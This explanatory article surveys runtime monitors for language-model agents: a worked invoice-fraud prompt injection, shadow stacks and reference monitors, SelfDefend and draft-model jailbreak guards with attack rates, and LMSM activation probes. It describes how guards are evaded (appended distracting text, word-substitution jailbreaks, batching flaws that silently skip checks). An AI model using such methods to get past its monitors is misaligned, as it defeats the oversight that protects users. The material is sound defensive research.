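# Runtime monitors and shadow models that check what a language model does

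## How an agent acts, and where a check can stand

A runtime monitor observes a language model while it runs and can allow, block or stop what it does. Some monitors are language models themselves and run beside the main one. Others are ordinary programs that apply fixed rules. Monitors matter more than they did a few years ago because companies now connect language models to tools that delete files, send messages and move money, and a bad output can cause harm before anyone reads it. Designers borrow from two older ideas in computer security: the shadow stack, a protected second copy of certain addresses in a running program, and the reference monitor, a small trusted component that allows or denies every access to a protected resource.

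### The agent loop

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model on its own as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and returns probabilities for the next one, with no side effects and no lasting state. The model becomes an agent when a program called the harness runs it in a loop, letting it call tools and read their results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

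The harness first builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools with their parameters, and the user's message. Most items in the prompt have a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest priority to lowest), which indicates how much weight their content should have. The model then outputs either a final message to the user or a tool call, a structured request with a tool name, arguments and an identifier. If it is a tool call, the harness parses and executes it, appends the result to the prompt under the same identifier, and queries the model again with the whole lengthened prompt. The loop ends when the model produces a message instead of another call. According to Bolin, an agent might make hundreds of calls before that.

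The model writes a request, and a conventional program acts on it, so the model never accesses a file or a bank account directly. A check can run between the request and the action.

An invented case shows the loop at work. A user asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice for 480 euros, which arrived by email. The agent has three tools:

- `read_mail` returns the text of a message.
- `lookup_supplier` returns the supplier's entry in the company's own register, including the bank account on file. Call it account A.
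- `pay(account, amount)` transfers the money.

An attacker has planted a line in the email saying that the supplier has changed banks and that payment should go to account B. In a good run, the model calls `read_mail`, takes the amount from the invoice, calls `lookup_supplier`, and requests `pay(A, 480)`. In a bad run, it calls the same three tools in the same order but requests `pay(B, 480)`. Without a check, the harness executes either request.

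### Why a rule in the prompt cannot enforce a limit

The planted line is a prompt injection, which is an instruction that someone places in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and that the model may then follow. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) faults developers for combining their own instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt and then treating the response as if a robust boundary separated the two. Current models enforce no such boundary. The roles in Codex's prompt mark priority, but Li and colleagues point out that a single model reads the developer's standing instructions, the user's message, tool results and file text together, and cannot separate one from another.

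The fault is older than AI. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recounts that a new signalling system fixed this in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel. He groups SQL injection and buffer overflows with the same fault. In SQL injection, the attacker mixes database commands into what should be a database entry, and in a buffer overflow, a piece of data runs on so long that the computer treats it as commands. Programmers have good remedies for SQL injection. Prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the same way, according to an explanation quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, because a language model only ever predicts the next token and does not distinguish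 data from instructions.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes a prompt to make the model give an answer that its developers trained it to refuse. The invoice case is not a jailbreak, because the user is honest and the attack arrives through the mail.

Adding a sentence to the system prompt that tells the model never to pay an account that appears only in an email may well help with the invoice. But *Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) points out that all such prompt-level controls share their context with the attacker's text, and shape what the model tends to do without checking what it does. The instruction can also disappear when a conversation outgrows the model's context window. The harness may then compact the conversation, replacing the history with a shorter version, and Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which standing constraints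 were lost at that step. If the model does request `pay(B, 480)`, the instruction can't stop the harness from executing the request, which by default it does with the full authority of the user on whose machine the agent runs. The "ring 0" in the title of Li and colleagues' paper refers to this authority, since ring 0 is the most privileged level of a processor.

### The shadow stack in ordinary programs

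When a program calls a function, the processor stores the return address, where the program should continue afterwards, on the stack, a region of memory that also holds the function's working data. On common processors, a buffer for incoming data lies just below the saved frame pointer (a bookkeeping value) and the return address (Depuydt, Gülmez and colleagues, 2024, *Do we still need canaries in the coal mine?*). A program that writes past the end of the buffer overwrites them.

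Suppose a program calls a function that reads a name, and the next instruction after the call is at address 104. The function reserves 8 bytes for the name, but an attacker supplies 24. The first eight fill the buffer, the next eight overwrite the frame pointer, and the last eight replace the return address with 900, the address of code the attacker wants to run. An unprotected program would then jump to 900. A shadow stack prevents this by keeping a second copy of the return address elsewhere.

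| Moment | Ordinary stack | Shadow stack |
|---|---|---|
| The call pushes the return address on both stacks | 104 | 104 |
| The overflow changes one copy | 900 | 104 |
| The return compares the copies | 900 | 104: mismatch, and the program ends |

The check tests whether two numbers are equal, so nobody has to estimate whether 900 looks suspicious. Depuydt and colleagues therefore class the shadow stack as deterministic. They contrast it with the stack canary, an older defence that places a random value in front of the return address and checks whether an overflow has changed it. That defence is only probabilistic, because an attacker who guesses or reads the canary can write it back unchanged. According to Burow, Zhang and Payer (2018) in *SoK*, a shadow stack enforces a one-to-one match between calls and returns.

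This works only if the second copy is protected. An attacker who could write to both stacks would put 900 on each, and the comparison would find no difference. On current x86-64 processors, the shadow stack is therefore kept in protected memory pages that only specific instructions can reach. Software-only versions are weaker, according to *PACStack* (Liljestrand, Nyman and colleagues, 2019), because an attacker who exploits a memory bug may work out where the copy is.

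The guarantee is also narrow. Burow and colleagues exclude data-only attacks, which alter a program's data but not its code addresses. A shadow stack also cannot detect a buffer overflow that never reaches the return address. When Depuydt and colleagues ran a large collection of deliberately faulty C and C++ programs, shadow stacks alone detected significantly fewer buffer overflows than canaries did, though much depended on how the compiler had arranged the stack.

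The idea of a shadow stack carries over to agents only partly. Li and colleagues classify prompt injection through outside content as control-flow hijacking by untrusted input, which is the attack that shadow stacks address. That fits an email that makes an agent forward a mailbox to a stranger. It fits the invoice less well, because the attack changes only one argument and leaves the order of the calls intact, which is closer to a data-only attack. A deeper difference is that the correct return address is available at the moment of the call, and the processor copies it before the function handles any of the attacker's data. When the user types "pay this invoice", nobody stores account A as the right answer. A monitor for agents therefore needs another standard of comparison, such as the judgement of a second model that screens the prompt while the first one answers, or rules that a program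 checks at every tool call.

### The reference monitor

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but worried that some of them might attack it from inside with their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report the Air Force commissioned, proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to another program, to data or to a device against a list of what the program's user may do. One can picture the list as a table with users and programs down the side, resources along the top, and permissions such as read or write in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for the monitor.

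- The mechanism must be tamper-proof. If an attacker can alter it, its verdicts are worth nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If some group of programs may bypass it, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same requirements.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) puts this more strongly: someone must be able to prove the mechanism correct.

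Anderson tested a commercial system of the time, the Honeywell 635 with its operating system GCOS III, against the requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran in a state that suspended this check, even when working on a user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system as a whole did not meet the requirements for a monitor either, because it had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and teams had repeatedly broken into it.

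Li and colleagues apply the same test to rules written in an agent's prompt and conclude that these satisfy none of the three requirements. Later text can override a rule, the harness does not consult the rule before a call, and verifying it would require analysing the entire model. The researchers also found the GCOS pattern in experiments on three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The access checks were inside individual tools, so a file write that the file tool refused still succeeded through the shell. Bolin acknowledges a similar boundary in Codex, whose sandbox covers the shell tool that Codex provides, while tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. Researchers have begun to measure a monitor's coverage, which is the share of an agent's possible routes to an effect that pass through the monitor.

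Purpose-built monitors do better, though perhaps not as well as one would hope. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) presents one that checks every tool call and makes its decisions without a language model. By the paper's own account, the monitor is only partially tamper-proof. The part simple enough to verify matches text patterns, and an adversary can get around it.

### Where the check can stand

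A monitor can examine the text that enters or leaves the model, which is where guard models usually work. A guard model is a separate, often smaller model that judges the main model's inputs, outputs or tool calls; Meta's Llama Guard is a well-known example. Zhang and colleagues note that guard models are independent of the main model and easy to update, but a guard on the output can judge a response only after the main model has written it. Zhang and colleagues place their own checks inside the model during generation, where a monitor can read the activations, the internal numbers from which the model computes each next token. A monitor can also work outside the model at the tool call, where it receives `pay(B, 480)` with both arguments filled in. *Kairos* (2026) puts the monitor further out, at the host computer's input and output layer, where it handles every event in both directions.

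At any of these places, the monitor needs a checkpoint, where execution or output pauses until the monitor reaches a decision. (Elsewhere in machine learning, "checkpoint" usually means a saved copy of a model's weights.) A monitor without a checkpoint can report that 480 euros went to account B but cannot prevent the transfer.

The position also fixes what the verdict can depend on. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal definition in which a monitor has an internal state $\mu$ and a decision function, mdecide, whose answer is always Allowed or Denied. When the agent makes a request, the function takes the state, the tool $t$ and the arguments. When the agent reads from an untrusted source, the monitor evaluates

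$$\text{mdecide}\;\mu\;t\;[\,]$$

with an empty list in place of the arguments, so its decision cannot depend on the content of what the agent is about to read. Such a monitor could forbid `read_mail` outright, at the price of leaving the invoice unpaid. It could not refuse to deliver this particular email because of the planted line. Its next opportunity is the call to `pay`.

*Kairos* also points out that a monitor that can only release or refuse an effect must decide when the agent proposes it. Such a monitor can therefore enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violation is already visible in the events so far, such as "Never pay an account that is missing from the supplier register." It cannot enforce "Pay only what the user really meant", because nobody can write down the user's intent in advance, so it will err towards either blocking legitimate work or releasing attacks.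 The paper instead proposes holding the effect in a staging area and validating it later, before it becomes final. The monitor then has to tell the agent about any refusal, or the agent will continue as if the payment had gone through.

### Two questions for every design

A monitor can fail in two separate ways, which Zhang and colleagues describe as failures of mediation correctness and policy effectiveness. Mediation correctness means that the required check ran on the right request and that the system enforced its verdict. In their setting, a server that answers many users at once, the system must keep each piece of evidence with the request it came from, run every evaluation required by the policy (the rules or criteria by which the monitor decides), and release nothing until those evaluations allow it. A check that crashes must never count as permission. Policy effectiveness means that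 the check, once it has run, tells harmful actions from harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues developed the two concepts for single-turn text and left tool outputs to future work, but the concepts apply readily to tool calls.

Good results for a check's policy are no evidence that its mediation works, or the reverse. In the invoice example, suppose a guard model recognises every fraudulent payment, but the harness sends the transfer without waiting for the answer. The mediation has failed even though the policy is excellent. Now suppose the harness holds every call to `pay` until a program has confirmed that the amount is below 500 euros. The mediation is faultless, but the policy allows `pay(B, 480)` because it checks only the amount.

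Mediation can also fail if an action changes after it is checked but before it is carried out. Burow and colleagues found that on x86 processors the best software design for a shadow stack leaves a brief gap between checking the return address and using it, in which an attacker with precise timing could change it again. An agent harness would have the same flaw if it submitted `pay(A, 480)` for approval and then executed the call with different arguments.

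A shadow stack's whole policy is that two addresses must be equal. For an agent, setting the policy is most of the difficulty, and a monitor can err by letting a harmful action through (a false negative) or by blocking a harmless one (a false positive). *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) offers a principle that suits the invoice example: information can inform a decision without granting authority. A document that the agent retrieves may supply facts, and a trusted directory may supply the evidence that settles who the authorised recipient is. On that principle, the email may supply the amount, but the account has to come from the register. This rule stops the payment to account B, even if the supplier really has changed banks and nobody has updated the register. An honest notice and a forged one can read exactly alike, so a monitor that examines only the email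 cannot tell them apart.

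## A second model that screens the prompt while the first one answers

In a jailbreak, unlike the invoice case, the user types the harmful request, so a monitor that reads only the user's text could detect it. In *LLMs Can Defend Themselves Against Jailbreaking in a Practical Manner* (February 2024), Wu, Wang and colleagues proposed running a second model beside the first to look for such requests. They called this arrangement a shadow stack, after the defence against buffer overflows, and borrowed the checkpoint from SCLib, an earlier defence for Android apps. Their premise was that every jailbreak, however disguised, eventually has to give the model a harmful prompt such as "how to make a bomb", and that existing models can recognise such a prompt if asked to look for it.

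The evidence at that point was a few manual trials. Wu and colleagues tried one example from each of three families of jailbreak on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and their only harmless prompt was a random sentence repeated five times. Later that year, *SELFDEFEND* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presented a full system of the same name and tested it against ten kinds of attack.

### From query to verdict

SelfDefend handles a query as follows.

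1. The system sends the user's query to two models at the same time: the target model, which will answer it, and the shadow model, which will check it.
2. The target model starts to answer as it normally would. The system stores the tokens in a cache and shows the user nothing yet.
3. The shadow model receives the same query inside a detection prompt, which tells it to examine the query instead of answering it.
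4. If the shadow model outputs "No", meaning that it found nothing wrong, the checkpoint opens and the system releases the answer. If it outputs a harmful passage instead, the user gets a fixed refusal that quotes the passage.

The shadow model can be another instance of the target model or a separate, cheaper model. SelfDefend doesn't need access to the target's internals, so it also works with closed models that a company can use only over the internet.

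Wang and colleagues wrote two detection prompts. Under the direct prompt, the shadow model must copy out any part of the query that might violate its safety policies or show an intention to jailbreak. Under the intent prompt, it must summarise in one sentence what the user really wants, then judge that summary. The intent prompt also contains two solved examples, one about obtaining someone's private data and one about cooking.

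The team gave up part of the original premise with the intent prompt, because some attacks contain no harmful passage to copy out. DrAttack, for example, breaks a request into fragments and swaps the harmful words for innocent ones. One of its prompts sets up a word game in which "banana" means an explosive charge, and then asks for a tutorial on making a banana. A guard with the direct prompt answered "No", while one with the intent prompt reported that the user wanted to make an explosive device.

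### The tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The first tests used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from early 2024, with each model serving as both target and shadow. Both are far behind current models, so the results are mostly of historical interest. The table gives the better detection prompt for each model, with attack success rates averaged over the ten attacks.

| Model in both roles | Detection prompt | Attack success without SelfDefend | Attack success with SelfDefend | Ordinary prompts answered, before and after |
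|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Intent | 0.655 | 0.236 | 0.977, 0.972 |
| GPT-4 | Direct | 0.315 | 0.050 | 0.973, 0.946 |

Results for individual attacks varied widely around the averages. With GPT-3.5, DrAttack's success rate fell only from 78% to 71%. With GPT-4, Puzzler, an attack that conveys the harmful request through clues, still succeeded in 26% of cases. The direct prompt also needed a capable model to work well. GPT-3.5 with that prompt, working alone as a guard, let through 96% of the prompts from an attack called AutoDAN, while 90% of them succeeded against an unguarded GPT-3.5.

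Screening had little effect on honest users. On 805 ordinary prompts from AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday questions and coding tasks, GPT-4's pass rate fell by 2.77%, so about 22 more prompts went unanswered.

The scoring was crude, though. For nine of the ten attacks, Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. A rambling, useless reply therefore counted as a success, and a harmful reply that included the word "illegal" counted as a refusal.

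### A smaller guard trained on GPT-4's verdicts

Using GPT-4 as the guard was expensive and would have required other companies to send their users' prompts to OpenAI. Wang and colleagues therefore used distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. They took the opening prompts from 38,961 conversations, published by Anthropic, in which people had tried to provoke an AI assistant. They collected GPT-4's verdict on each opening prompt under both detection prompts, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7b, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on these verdicts to produce two guards, one for each detection prompt.

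The team compared the tuned guards with seven other defences in 60 scenarios (ten attacks on each of six target models), and SelfDefend did best in 55. The maximum extra delay in any attack scenario fell from 1.56 seconds with GPT-4 to 0.39 seconds with the tuned guards.

The 55 wins somewhat overstate SelfDefend's advantage. Its score counts an attack as stopped if either the guard or the target model refuses, while the scores for Llama Guard and some of the other rivals count only what the guard itself caught. Comparing the guards alone is fairer, and it gives SelfDefend a modest lead. On average, its two tuned guards let through 22.03% (direct) and 18.39% (intent) of the attacks, and Llama Guard 3 let through 26.26%. Their training data was entirely in English, though, and on 315 harmful prompts in Bengali the direct guard alone let through about three quarters, roughly twice as many as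 Llama Guard 3.

Wang and colleagues also tried running both guards at once and blocking a prompt if either flagged it. This caught more attacks but also blocked a few more ordinary prompts.

A guard that reads the attacker's text can also be attacked. Wang and colleagues tested this with HouYi, a tool that searches for distracting text to append to a harmful request so that the guard answers "No". It got 21% of 100 requests past the direct guard and 17% past the intent guard. They consider these rates low. The rates may be low enough for a chat service that only wants to reduce abuse, but hardly for a system where one missed attack can transfer money.

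In a harder test, each prompt had one part optimised against the target and another against the guard. Averaged over three attack methods, 19.3% of these prompts got past SelfDefend with the direct guard and 2.3% with the intent guard. Summarising the request seems to make the guard harder to steer.

### Later work on screening prompts

*Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a review by several of the SelfDefend researchers, classes SelfDefend as a guard that checks a prompt before the model processes it. Wang, Ji and colleagues warn that such guards may have trouble detecting new jailbreaks that show no clear pattern. They also separate two measures that the early tests had mixed: the share of attacks that get past the guard, and the share that also draw a harmful answer from the target model.

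The guard alone can let through far more attacks than succeed against the whole system. *SelfGrader* (2026) retested SelfDefend, using the direct prompt to guard Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and reports averages of 6.29 and 43.69. The first appears to be the percentage of attacks that succeeded against the whole system, and the second the percentage that the guard alone let through. If so, the target model's own training stopped many of the attacks that the guard missed. The second figure reached 87.88 for ActorAttack, which spreads an attack over several turns of a conversation. SelfDefend doesn't judge a conversation as a whole, so it can easily miss such an attack.

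Screening a prompt is difficult partly because the prompt may not reveal what answer it will produce. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a garbled request for a fake news story meant to cause panic. Llama Guard 2 passed the request when given only the prompt, but flagged it when given the reply as well. Waiting for a large model's full reply is slow, however, and with one of the paper's target models it took more than 334 seconds to catch an attack this way.

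Their solution is to have a tiny model answer first. A jailbreak written for one model often works on others, so a small "draft model" that receives the same prompt may also produce something harmful. In the main tests, the draft model had 125 or 135 million parameters and wrote 20 responses to each prompt. Llama Guard 2 then read each draft together with the prompt and gave it a label $\ell_i$, which is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. The safeguard blocks the prompt if

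$$\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\ell_i > \tau$$

where $b$ is the number of drafts and $\tau$ is a threshold. Cai and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.15. With 20 drafts, three unsafe ones are exactly 15% and the prompt passes, while a fourth blocks it. Only a prompt that passes reaches the target model. The safeguard therefore runs before the answer and not beside it, and it took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds to stop an attack, against 0.3 to 0.4 seconds for Llama Guard 2 with the prompt alone.

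Compared with that prompt-only guard, the draft models reduced the rate of missed attacks by an average of 32.4%, while accuracy on benign prompts stayed at 98%. The reduction again varied widely, and Cai and colleagues report a standard deviation of 32.92%. With the smaller draft model, the reduction was 57% for GCG, which appends an optimised string of tokens to the request, but only 7.74% for AutoDAN, whose prompts transferred less well to small models.

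An attacker who knows about the safeguard could look for prompts that work on the target and fail on the draft model. Cai and colleagues write down the objective this attacker would optimise and argue that differences between the models' vocabularies make the search difficult. They didn't run the attack, so it is still unclear how well the safeguard would resist it.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that a fast guard can catch every attack. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that, under a cryptographic assumption about time-lock puzzles, a prompt filter that runs much faster than the model it protects cannot always recognise harmful prompts. A time-lock puzzle takes a certain amount of computation to open. Roughly, an attacker can hide a request in a puzzle that the model has enough time to solve but the filter doesn't. The proof constructs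 a model with this weakness but does not show that any deployed model has it.

An attack success rate of zero means little without the false positive rate, because a guard can stop every attack by refusing everything. *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026) tested Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. No attack succeeded, but Prompt Guard also blocked every harmless prompt in XSTest, a benchmark that checks for excessive refusals. Without any added defence, the Llama model refused 8% of those prompts.

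### No correct copy to compare with

A processor's shadow stack stores the correct return address, so the processor only has to compare it with the address the program is about to return to. SelfDefend has no stored correct answer to compare against, so nothing in the system can confirm that the shadow model's assessment of a query is right.

In one of Wang and colleagues' failure cases, a prompt asked for a neutral blog post on the pros and cons of payday loans for someone who needs to fund a gambling addiction. The attacker's original goal had been a post that encouraged addicts to take such loans. The intent guard summarised the request correctly and passed it, while the direct guard flagged it. A check on whether 104 equals 900 has one correct answer, but reasonable people could disagree about which guard was right here.

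The two "copies" are also less independent than the name suggests, because the shadow model has to read the attacker's text to screen it. When the same model plays both roles, a prompt that fools one instance may well fool the other. This seems to have happened when GPT-4 was tested against PAIR, an attack in which another model rewrites the prompt until it works. Taken separately, the target failed in 33% of cases and the shadow model in 11%. If these failures had been unrelated, both would have failed together in about 4% of cases, but they did so in 10%.

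The draft-model safeguard differs from a true shadow stack. A second model produces its own answer, but the system never compares the drafts with the target's answer. A guard model evaluates the drafts instead, and its evaluation can also be wrong.

Like a shadow stack, a shadow model is separate from what it checks. The target model cannot write to the shadow model's context, and an attacker has to defeat two instances that work under different instructions. This makes an attack harder, but it does not provide the guarantee that a shadow stack provides for return addresses.

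### Why a payment has to wait

Wang and colleagues define the extra delay as the total time with SelfDefend minus the time that the target model needs alone. In three of the four GPT configurations, this was zero for more than 95% of ordinary prompts. The reason is that the two models work at the same time. If the answer takes $t$ seconds and the verdict takes $s$ seconds, the extra delay is in effect

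$$\Delta d = \max(0,\; s - t)$$

Suppose the answer takes 4 seconds and the verdict takes half a second. The user still has the complete answer after 4 seconds, but sees the first words after half a second at the earliest. The check delays the complete answer only when the answer takes less time than the verdict. Wang and colleagues give this as the likely reason for GPT-4's longer delays on jailbreak prompts, which it often refused in a sentence or two.

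This definition matters when comparing systems. Wang and colleagues report a mean extra delay of 0.032 seconds for SelfDefend with the tuned direct guard and 0.510 seconds for Llama Guard. *SelfGrader* reverses the ranking, listing latencies of 1.73 seconds for SelfDefend and 0.71 seconds for Llama Guard. This could be because the later figures cover the guard's whole running time, including the part of SelfDefend's that overlaps with the first model's answer.

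Holding an answer in a cache works because unread text has no effect. If the verdict is bad, the system deletes the text. Deleting text doesn't undo a bank transfer, so the checkpoint has to hold tool calls too, and the harness has to wait for the verdict before running them, however long it takes.

A shadow model can still check the user's prompt while the target writes its first tool call, because the prompt exists before the target starts. A check on a call such as `pay(B, 480)` can't start until the target has written the arguments, so all of the check's running time adds to the delay. Half a second is hardly noticeable for one payment, but it adds up to 100 seconds over a run of 200 calls. A designer could save some of this time by letting a harmless read such as `lookup_supplier` run during its check, because the harness can still discard the result.

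### The invoice

In the invoice example, the user types "pay this invoice", and SelfDefend sends the request to both models. With the direct prompt, the shadow model finds no harmful passage. With the intent prompt, it summarizes the request as something like "the user wants to pay a supplier". It correctly outputs "No", and the checkpoint lets the first model's answer through.

SelfDefend screens the user's query, but the attack arrives later, when the agent calls `read_mail` and the planted line about the new bank account enters the context in a tool result. The shadow model never receives that line. Wang and colleagues' prompt injection test doesn't cover this case, because it placed the distracting text in the query and aimed it at the guard.

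A designer could extend SelfDefend to send every tool result through the shadow model. That might catch a crude injection, such as an email that tells the agent to ignore its instructions and forward the mailbox. It would probably miss this one, because a sentence about a supplier changing banks violates no safety policy. The draft-model safeguard would do no better, since a tiny model's 20 drafts in reply to "pay this invoice" would contain nothing that Llama Guard would flag. With any of these checks in place, the agent would most likely still request `pay(B, 480)`, and the harness would carry it out.

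## Checks inside the inference engine

SelfDefend's guard works on text alone, so it has to interpret an attacker's words itself. A company that runs its own model can also monitor the computation that produces each word. This computation happens in the inference engine, the software that loads the model, receives requests from many users and generates the answers. Zhang and colleagues built their framework, Language Model Security Modules (LMSM), into the vLLM engine.

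### What a monitor can read there

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called an activation. Some of these numbers reflect what the text is about, including whether it is harmful.

A probe is a small classifier that extracts this information. It multiplies each number in the activation $x$ by a fitted weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

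$$m = w^\top x + b$$

The probe reports a match if the margin $m$ exceeds a threshold. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. With activations $x = (2, -1, 3)$, weights $w = (0.5, 1, 1)$ and bias $b = -2$, the margin is $m = w \cdot x + b = 1 - 1 + 3 - 2 = 1$, which is above a threshold of zero. A developer finds $w$ and $b$ by running labelled examples through the model and adjusting both until the margins separate the harmful examples from the harmless ones.

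A sparse autoencoder, which needs no such labels, is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Many features each respond to a single concept, such as malware, so an operator can write a rule about that concept's feature. A transcoder also produces sparse features, but it learns to reproduce what one part of the model computes from the activation rather than the activation itself. The transcoder in LMSM has 163,840 features, and the rules use 15 of them.

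### A shared path for every detector

LMSM takes its design from Linux Security Modules, a framework in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. More than two decades ago, several projects built competing access controls for Linux. Rather than choose one, the kernel developers added fixed hooks just before each access to a file or other internal object, where the kernel calls a replaceable module to decide whether to allow the access. The kernel ensures that each decision concerns the right process and object, calls the module every time, and enforces its decision.

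Operators can replace two parts of LMSM, the backend and the policy. The backend turns activations into named scores, and the policy decides what those scores allow. A rule in the policy can refuse a request or stop its output, but it cannot grant permission or cancel another rule, so adding a rule can only make the policy stricter. The shared path between the activations and the user handles mediation correctness, whichever backend and policy the operator installs.

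### Keeping evidence with its request

Keeping each score with its request is difficult because engines use continuous batching. A graphics processor works most efficiently on many requests at once, so the engine gives each one a row in a shared batch and computes the next token for all of them in a single forward pass, one run through the model's layers. When a request finishes, the engine gives its row to a waiting one, even if other requests in the batch are still being answered.

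Suppose a monitor stores its scores by batch row. Ana asks for malware, and her answer builds up a high score in row 2. The engine then moves her request to row 1, where the stored score comes from somebody's question about train times, so the monitor releases the malware. Ben's request for a soup recipe takes over row 2, and the monitor blocks it because of Ana's score.

LMSM stores scores under each request's identifier and starts every new request with an empty record. Zhang and colleagues ran 37,488 requests through shared batches and found no score or decision assigned to the wrong request. They then removed both safeguards and left the detectors and rules unchanged. Without any attack on the monitor, ordinary batching changed 904 of 1,704 decisions, and the engine released 878 responses to harmful prompts from the HarmBench collection that the same policy had previously refused.

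The 878 overturned refusals did not necessarily release harmful answers. Without any monitor, the model gave harmful answers to only about 39% of HarmBench prompts, so many of the released responses were probably harmless, including refusals by the model itself.

Even with correct bookkeeping, the probe policies can reach different decisions on the same prompt, because on default settings the rounding in a forward pass depends slightly on which other requests share the batch. In tests that submitted the same prompt twice, the decisions differed in 0.8% to 6.3% of pairs. An engine mode that removes this effect made all 5,964 pairs agree, but it reduces throughput.

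### Recording whether the check ran

An engine can also skip a check without raising an error. To save time, vLLM records a sequence of operations on the graphics processor once and then replays it without running the surrounding Python code. A monitor written as a Python function doesn't run during the replay, and vLLM returns the answer as though it had passed the check.

LMSM therefore places its capture step inside the recorded sequence. Each time it copies the activations, it also saves the current step number. If the engine is at step 40 but the saved number is still 39, the activations are stale and the observation for step 40 is missing. At the end of each request, LMSM assigns the request one of three outcomes.

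| Outcome | What happened | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | Every required observation and evaluation took place | Whatever the policy decided |
| Not reached | The answer ended before the evaluation was due | Whatever the operator chose for this case: the answer, with a note in the record, or a refusal |
| Execution failed | An observation was missing, or an evaluation was due and did not run | A fixed refusal |

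No rule fires when a check finishes and finds nothing, when it is never triggered, or when it breaks. A monitor that releases all output unless a rule fires would therefore release it in all three cases. One of LMSM's policies checks an answer only once, after 64 tokens, so it would never check a harmful answer of 40 tokens.

Combining "not reached" with "failed" would also be a problem, because an operator would have to refuse both or release both. Refusing both would turn away every user with a short question, while releasing both would let answers through whenever the monitor broke, and an attacker might find a way to break it. In tests, LMSM marked short answers correctly in all 5,704 cases. When the team removed observations from 416 requests, all 416 received the fixed refusal.

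### Holding the text back

Chat services usually show an answer while the model is still writing it. If the service sends tokens immediately and the policy evaluates at token 64, the user may already have the first 63 tokens of a set of instructions when the refusal comes. LMSM's release gate prevents this by holding the whole response until generation ends. The design would also let a service stream text by holding each token only until the evaluations covering it finish, but a later refusal couldn't withdraw text the user had already received.

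The policy's schedule determines how much text the evaluations cover. The Checkpoint schedule evaluates once, combining evidence from the prompt and the first 64 tokens, so an answer that turns harmful at token 500 can pass even when the mediation works perfectly. The Anytime schedule evaluates after every token and acts at the first score above the threshold, which happened at a median of 14 tokens in the tests.

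### How well the probes worked

Zhang and colleagues tested the probe policies on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers to harmful prompts and XSTest's 250 harmless prompts to measure false refusals.

| Policy | HarmBench attack success | XSTest false refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 39.4% | 0.8% |
| Checkpoint | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Anytime | 5.5% | 5.2% |

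With Checkpoint, harmful answers to the 602 HarmBench prompts fell from about 237 to about 20, while false refusals rose from 2 to about 8. Anytime covers more text but did worse on both measures, perhaps because a decision after a dozen tokens is based on less evidence.

The measured rate of harmful responses depends on which classifier judges them. HarmBench's own classifier labeled 50.1% of responses harmful without enforcement and 8.4% with Checkpoint. The reduction is still large, but 8.4% is more than twice the share that Llama Guard 3 labeled harmful with Checkpoint.

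The team also compared Checkpoint with a Llama Guard 3 filter on the finished text, using a third model as judge. Harmful answers got through on 3.3% of HarmBench prompts with the filter, 1.7% with Checkpoint, and 0.5% with both. The filter wrongly refused honest users less often, at 1.1% compared with 3.1% for Checkpoint.

LMSM kept at least 96% of vLLM's normal throughput. The same Checkpoint policy kept only 35% to 49% when it ran in an ordinary Python function, because running it there forced the engine to stop using its recorded sequences.

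A rule can use only information that the activations represent and the features separate out. Rules built on features not trained for safety gave uneven results. The transcoder's cybercrime rule reduced attack success in its category from 46.5% to 1.0%, while a rule for chemical and biological harm, built on a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-3-4B, reduced attack success in its category only from 46.3% to 25.9%.

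### Probes in commercial models

Companies already use probes on much larger models, mainly because probes need little extra computation. The engine has already computed the activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on all layers of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

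Their system, developed at Anthropic to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, had to solve a problem in training. The labels describe whole exchanges, but the probe has to score each token as it arrives. Imagine two conversations that open with the same innocent chemistry question, after which one turns to nerve gas. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for the shared opening, since half the examples that begin this way have the label "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues instead give the training error at position $t$ the weight

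$$\omega_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

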